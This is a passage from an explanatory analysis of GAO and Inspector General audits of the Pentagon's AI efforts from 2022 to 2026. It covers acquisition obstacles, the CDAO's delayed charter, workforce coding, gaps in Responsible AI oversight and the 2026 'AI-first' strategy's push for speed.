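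I think the agreement is still strong evidence because the sources have different interests. Companies gain from looser contracts, and the Joint AI Center gained from demand for its shared tools, but research officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate how bad DOD's data were. The obstacles are also specific enough to be believable, such as the reported shortage of spare computers on the U-2.

GAO does not rank these obstacles, and none of this evidence measures how much delay or cost each one causes. Removing an obstacle helps only if it is the one holding a project up. If a contract takes two years to award and labeling the data takes six months of the same period, faster labeling saves no time. A DOD official with $50 million to spend could not tell from the 2022 report whether to spend it on labels, engineers or computers.

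GAO's April 2026 audit comes closest to repeating the exercise. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at DOD, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements. The four DOD acquisitions were Maven, Project Linchpin, an Air Force chatbot, and a targeting system for the Army's XM30 combat vehicle. GAO also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. It kept the challenges that most of the five agencies raised, grouped them into six areas, and confirmed that all five agencies faced them. The findings again cannot be generalized beyond the sample.

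| Obstacle in the 2022 report | Closest challenge area in the 2026 audit |
|---|---|
| Slow, linear acquisition | Traditional time frames and contract approaches |
| Too few skilled staff | Access to subject matter experts |
| Unusable data | Protections for government data and intellectual property |
| Reluctance to trust AI | Early testing and continuous evaluation |
| No shared digital infrastructure | No separate area |
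| Cyberattack | No separate area |
| Fitting AI into weapons | No separate area |
| Not listed | Defining requirements and contract terms |
| Not listed | Pricing and overall cost |

DOD may still have the problems in the missing rows. Four of the five agencies do not buy weapons, so GAO's method would have dropped a problem like the U-2's, however serious. Slow contracts and scarce experts appear in both reports, and the civilian agencies have these problems too, which suggests that they come more from federal purchasing in general than from anything specific to DOD.

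Cost is the most important obstacle to add. The Army rejected one proposal for the XM30's AI with license fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. That rejected price doesn't show what AI costs DOD, but it does show that a system can fail on price even when the technology is available. Linchpin officials said that buyers often budget for training a model and forget the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

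Officials at all four agencies in the audit also told GAO that they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own. GAO found that none of the agencies required staff to record systematically what they had learned from buying it. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing ones to justify its cost. The department recorded no lessons from it, although it had several other AI projects with the same purpose. GAO recommended that DOD and the other three agencies require officials to collect such lessons, including contract clauses that worked, and submit them to a shared federal repository, and all four agreed.

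## What later audits found

Most of the remedies in GAO's 2022 report had a delivery date. The Joint AI Center was responsible for nearly all of them, and it had invested about $610 million from fiscal year 2019 to fiscal year 2021, partly to address these obstacles. The center's budgets for 2019 and 2021 total $367 million, which would leave $243 million for 2020. The $610 million therefore looks like the center's whole budget for the three years rather than money set aside for the remedies.

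| Remedy | Purpose | Promised date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Teach AI skills to six groups, from senior leaders to end users | Pilots and expansion through October 2022 |
| Tradewind | Get from a stated need to a prototype agreement in 30 to 60 days | January 2022 |
| Data preparation contracts | Let any DOD component hire approved companies to clean, label and secure its data | February 2022 |
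| Joint Common Foundation | Give developers shared tools, data and computing power | In limited use since March 2021, classified work by fiscal year 2023 |
| AI Data Accelerator | Link weapons and regional commands through a network that can run AI | Contract award in December 2021 |
| Testing contracts | Give components independent tests of their AI | March 2022 |

The center had also signed agreements with six vendors to supply experts in 16 job categories. By October 2021, DOD had committed about $8.1 million to them, not including training costs. This was a small sum for a problem that the National Security Commission on AI had ranked first.

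DOD did not plan to require anyone to use these tools. Center officials told GAO that they wanted tools simple enough that components would choose to use them, and that they did not want to stifle the military services' existing work. This was reasonable, but a shared platform reduces duplication only if components use it. The Army had started its own AI development platform, Coeus, before the Joint Common Foundation existed, and planned to link the two later. In July 2021, the Joint Common Foundation had 100 users and seven projects, when DOD's inventory listed 685 projects.

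DOD officials told GAO in January 2023 that they had merged the platform's key parts into Advana, DOD's data analytics platform. In September 2025, the CDAO confirmed that DOD had discontinued support for the original platform and said that users across the department had adopted other solutions. GAO's summary of the CDAO's memo does not include the names of these solutions or the number of people who use them.

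DOD kept Tradewind in use. An acquisition official told GAO that DOD awarded the first agreements under it in early 2021, before the marketplace was due to be fully working, and expected to make dozens of awards in fiscal year 2023. This is evidence that DOD used Tradewind, but not that awards took 30 to 60 days. Even a 30-day award would only help a project reach the prototype stage, and the "valley of death" comes after that.

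In its later audits of DOD's AI management, GAO made no recommendations about the data preparation contracts, the AI Data Accelerator or the testing contracts. Its public tracking of recommendations therefore does not show whether DOD delivered these efforts.

### From description to recommendations

Where the weapons report only described DOD's difficulties, GAO put recommendations into other audits, each on a narrower part of the problem.

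| GAO audit | Subject | Recommendations | Closed | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 (GAO-22-105834) | Strategy, inventory and collaboration | 7 | 6 | August 2026 |
| June 2023 (GAO-23-105850) | Guidance for buying AI | 4 | 0 | May 2025 |
| December 2023 (GAO-24-105645) | AI workforce | 3 | 0 | May 2026 |
| October 2026 (GAO-27-107837) | Responsible AI | 2 | 0 | October 2026 |

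The first is the public version of the companion report. GAO had reviewed nine of DOD's AI strategies and plans and found that none fully described the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI. DOD agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO has since closed six as implemented.

GAO closes a recommendation when it judges that an agency's actions meet the recommendation's intent. For all six recommendations, DOD produced the kind of document GAO had asked for, such as a strategy, a roadmap or a glossary. But a problem can persist after the document is written, and the Joint Common Foundation is the clearest example. GAO had recommended a roadmap for developing the platform and bringing users onto it. DOD wrote one and then dropped the platform, and GAO accepted the roadmap and the platform's replacements together as meeting the recommendation's intent. That is a generous reading, because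 the later evidence that people had adopted the replacements was DOD's own memo.

GAO closed the recommendation on common terminology because the CDAO issued a glossary memo in September 2023. But GAO's page for the workforce audit cites a memo from the same month on the same subject and adds that DOD's plans still use inconsistent terms, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent". GAO also closed the recommendation for an inventory roadmap, although CDAO officials still thought in 2026 that their count of 378 use cases was probably too low, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

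The seventh recommendation, to define who does what when DOD's components work together on AI, is still open. DOD expected to publish a charter for the CDAO by October 2024 and a directive on the components' roles after that. It issued the charter in November 2024, but in August 2026 officials were still coordinating the directive and an update to the charter. They now expect to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

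### Buying AI and counting the people who work on it

GAO conducted the June 2023 audit in response to the same Senate provision as the weapons report. It asked 13 companies how they buy AI successfully. The companies came from defense, banking, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and other industries. GAO chose them for their expertise, using public information and advice from its own specialists. It grouped their answers into five steps: understand the need, make a business case, adapt the contract, test what vendors propose, and plan for what comes after. Some companies stressed negotiating intellectual property and data rights, which several of Tradewind's guides also cover.

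GAO acknowledges that its sample can't be generalized. It also did not compare the companies in its sample with any that had bought AI badly, so the audit shows what experienced buyers think about but not which habits made them successful. The audit's stronger finding is that DOD had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no timeline for writing any. The military services had no guidance of their own either, although service officials said it would help.

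GAO recommended that the CDAO make department-wide guidance a priority, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each write their own guidance afterward. All agreed. In this order, a delay in the department-wide guidance also delays the guidance from all three services. In its latest updates, which run to May 2025, GAO lists the first recommendation as partially addressed and the other three as open. The CDAO had drafted a decision aid for buyers, but it was still in internal review.

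The Air Force said in November 2024, and the Navy in February 2025, that they would act once the CDAO issued its AI strategy, although the CDAO had already issued one in November 2023. They were presumably waiting for something more specific, but the offices may not have agreed on which document came next. Some Navy commands had begun to draft their own policy while the recommendation remained open. Still, DOD officials told GAO in 2026 that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

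For the workforce audit, GAO reviewed laws, guidance and DOD's plans, and interviewed officials. DOD normally tracks a workforce by defining its jobs and then marking them with codes in its personnel databases. It had defined the AI jobs but had not decided who would assign the codes, write the qualifications and update the guidance, or by when. As a result, DOD could not count its AI staff or forecast how many it would need. Without those numbers, it had no good way to tell whether training and contracted experts were reducing the shortage.

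GAO recommended that DOD assign the work, set a timeline and make its personnel plan consistent with its other strategies. DOD at first agreed only in part. In August 2024, it sent GAO a plan to finish the coding by September 2026 and the rest of the workforce identification by March 2027, and said it would need more money. A year later, it had not given GAO any further update. GAO considers the recommendation on the personnel plan partially addressed because the new version includes trials of faster hiring for AI talent.

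### The office in charge

The CDAO appears in most of these recommendations. In 2024, the DoD Inspector General evaluated the office's AI strategy and policy. The evaluation was originally meant to cover how the office buys and develops AI as well, but the evaluators dropped that part after they found that basic policy was missing.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense had ordered a charter for the CDAO by June 1, 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it required and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. DOD had formed the CDAO from four organizations, including the Joint AI Center, and the evaluators found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to those four. The draft charter and its accompanying instruction dealt with six of those documents. The CDAO and DOD's chief information officer also disagreed about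 who was responsible for "digital infrastructure" because they understood the term differently.

The DoD Inspector General concluded that DOD "may not be effectively implementing or achieving the full benefits of AI". Its evaluators did not measure those benefits, and they interviewed officials from four headquarters offices but none from the military services, so they have stronger evidence of confusion at headquarters than of harm below it. The CDAO's acting policy chief conceded that the claim was credible but blamed DOD's division into separate organizations that do not work together. The evaluators replied that they had no evidence for that cause. Before publishing, they closed one recommendation, which called for a plan to carry out the 2023 strategy. The other, on the charter and the instruction, was open in November 2024, the month the CDAO issued its charter.

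In August 2025, GAO reported, DOD moved the CDAO from directly under the Deputy Secretary to under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The move may bring the office closer to DOD's laboratories, but it has also added delay. DOD had to revise the charter, which was nine months old, and the CDAO gave the restructuring as its reason for not filling vacancies.

### Responsible AI in practice

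GAO's October 2026 audit examined whether DOD follows its own rules for safe and trustworthy AI. DOD's policy rests on the 2020 ethical principles and on six tenets, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, that the Deputy Secretary set out in a May 2021 memo. The tenets are not binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction".

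Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, GAO surveyed 10 components about one AI use case each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies, two of which deal with intelligence. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks with little supervision.

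EconoTimes gives the main results:

- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system were aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and seven said that someone would.
- Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.
- Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward actual oversight activities.

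The first result matters most because developers and testers work from a program's requirements, so a tenet left out of them may never be tested. In 2021, the Joint AI Center was working on turning the ethical principles into testable requirements. Four years later, the teams behind at least four systems had apparently not done this.

Some of the other answers are less worrying than they look. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. A team years from deployment may not have planned its monitoring yet. The six teams that had identified risks may also have been more careful than the four that had not, since most military systems carry some risk.

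GAO warns that the survey cannot be generalized to the rest of DOD. Even if GAO had picked the 10 cases at random, four out of 10 would be consistent with a true share from about 12 to 74 percent. Respondents were also describing their own projects and had some reason to make them look good. The results show that these gaps exist in DOD, including in work on targeting and surveillance, but not how common they are.

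Two respondents described obstacles outside their teams' control. A Marine Corps respondent said DOD's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the sensitive work takes place. An Air Force respondent said companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models, Bot Mutiny reported.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where components discuss such difficulties, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four components ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what other components did while it was setting up its own oversight.

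A 2023 memo authorized 10 positions for Responsible AI in the CDAO's office, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring.

DOD's 2022 plan for Responsible AI has 64 lines of effort, each assigned to a particular office. In April 2026, the CDAO's records listed 29 as incomplete, so DOD had finished 35, or 55 percent. DOD had aimed for 56 percent by the end of fiscal year 2024 and 76 percent a year later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). If those targets are right, DOD still hadn't met the first one about a year and a half after it was due. The percentage is a crude measure, since one of the first efforts DOD completed was to have components name or hire someone to lead the work. Bureaucracy Times also reported that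 GAO found the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no metrics for how well components were putting Responsible AI into practice.

### DOD's case for speed

In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force and set new timelines for development. It also changed what Responsible AI means. GAO reported that the strategy directs DOD to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. DOD's dispute with Anthropic is about this issue and who decides how the military uses a model. Removing a vendor's restrictions does not prevent a model from misidentifying targets, such as by mistaking a truck for a missile launcher.

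Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech at SpaceX the same month, quoted by NPR. He called it unacceptable that DOD's staff and committees take months or years to act. He argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", presumably meaning systems that do not behave quite as intended.

The audits partly support his view. DOD issued one office's charter 29 months late, and many of GAO's recommendations call for more documents of this kind. But the Responsible AI council could not have slowed anyone down while it was not meeting, and components said they missed its help. Leaving seven posts empty would speed up a weapon program only if the people in them would have caused delays.

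DOD also used to argue that Responsible AI would speed up adoption. In its 2022 plan, it said that people adopt AI faster when they trust it, which fits what officials had told GAO about hesitant operators. GAO makes the same argument in its 2026 audit. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether checks speed up adoption by building trust or slow it down by adding steps. Some checks probably do the first and others the second, but DOD cannot tell which effect is larger while it measures only finished tasks.

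The survey can't be used to settle this either, because it closed five months before the strategy appeared and so covers DOD before the push for speed. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the CDAO has since started projects such as Agent Network, which is meant to put AI agents into command systems like Maven, and Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and testing. Ender's Foundry could make systems safer as well as faster to field if it finds failures early.

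In October 2026, GAO recommended that DOD give the working council a charter setting out its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that DOD address the Responsible AI staff shortage. DOD agreed to both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. The staffing recommendation will be harder to carry out, because DOD had told GAO before agreeing to it that it was unlikely to hire.

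GAO cannot force an agency to follow its advice, so in the same report it suggested that Congress consider requiring DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. DOD had agreed at least partly with all of them.
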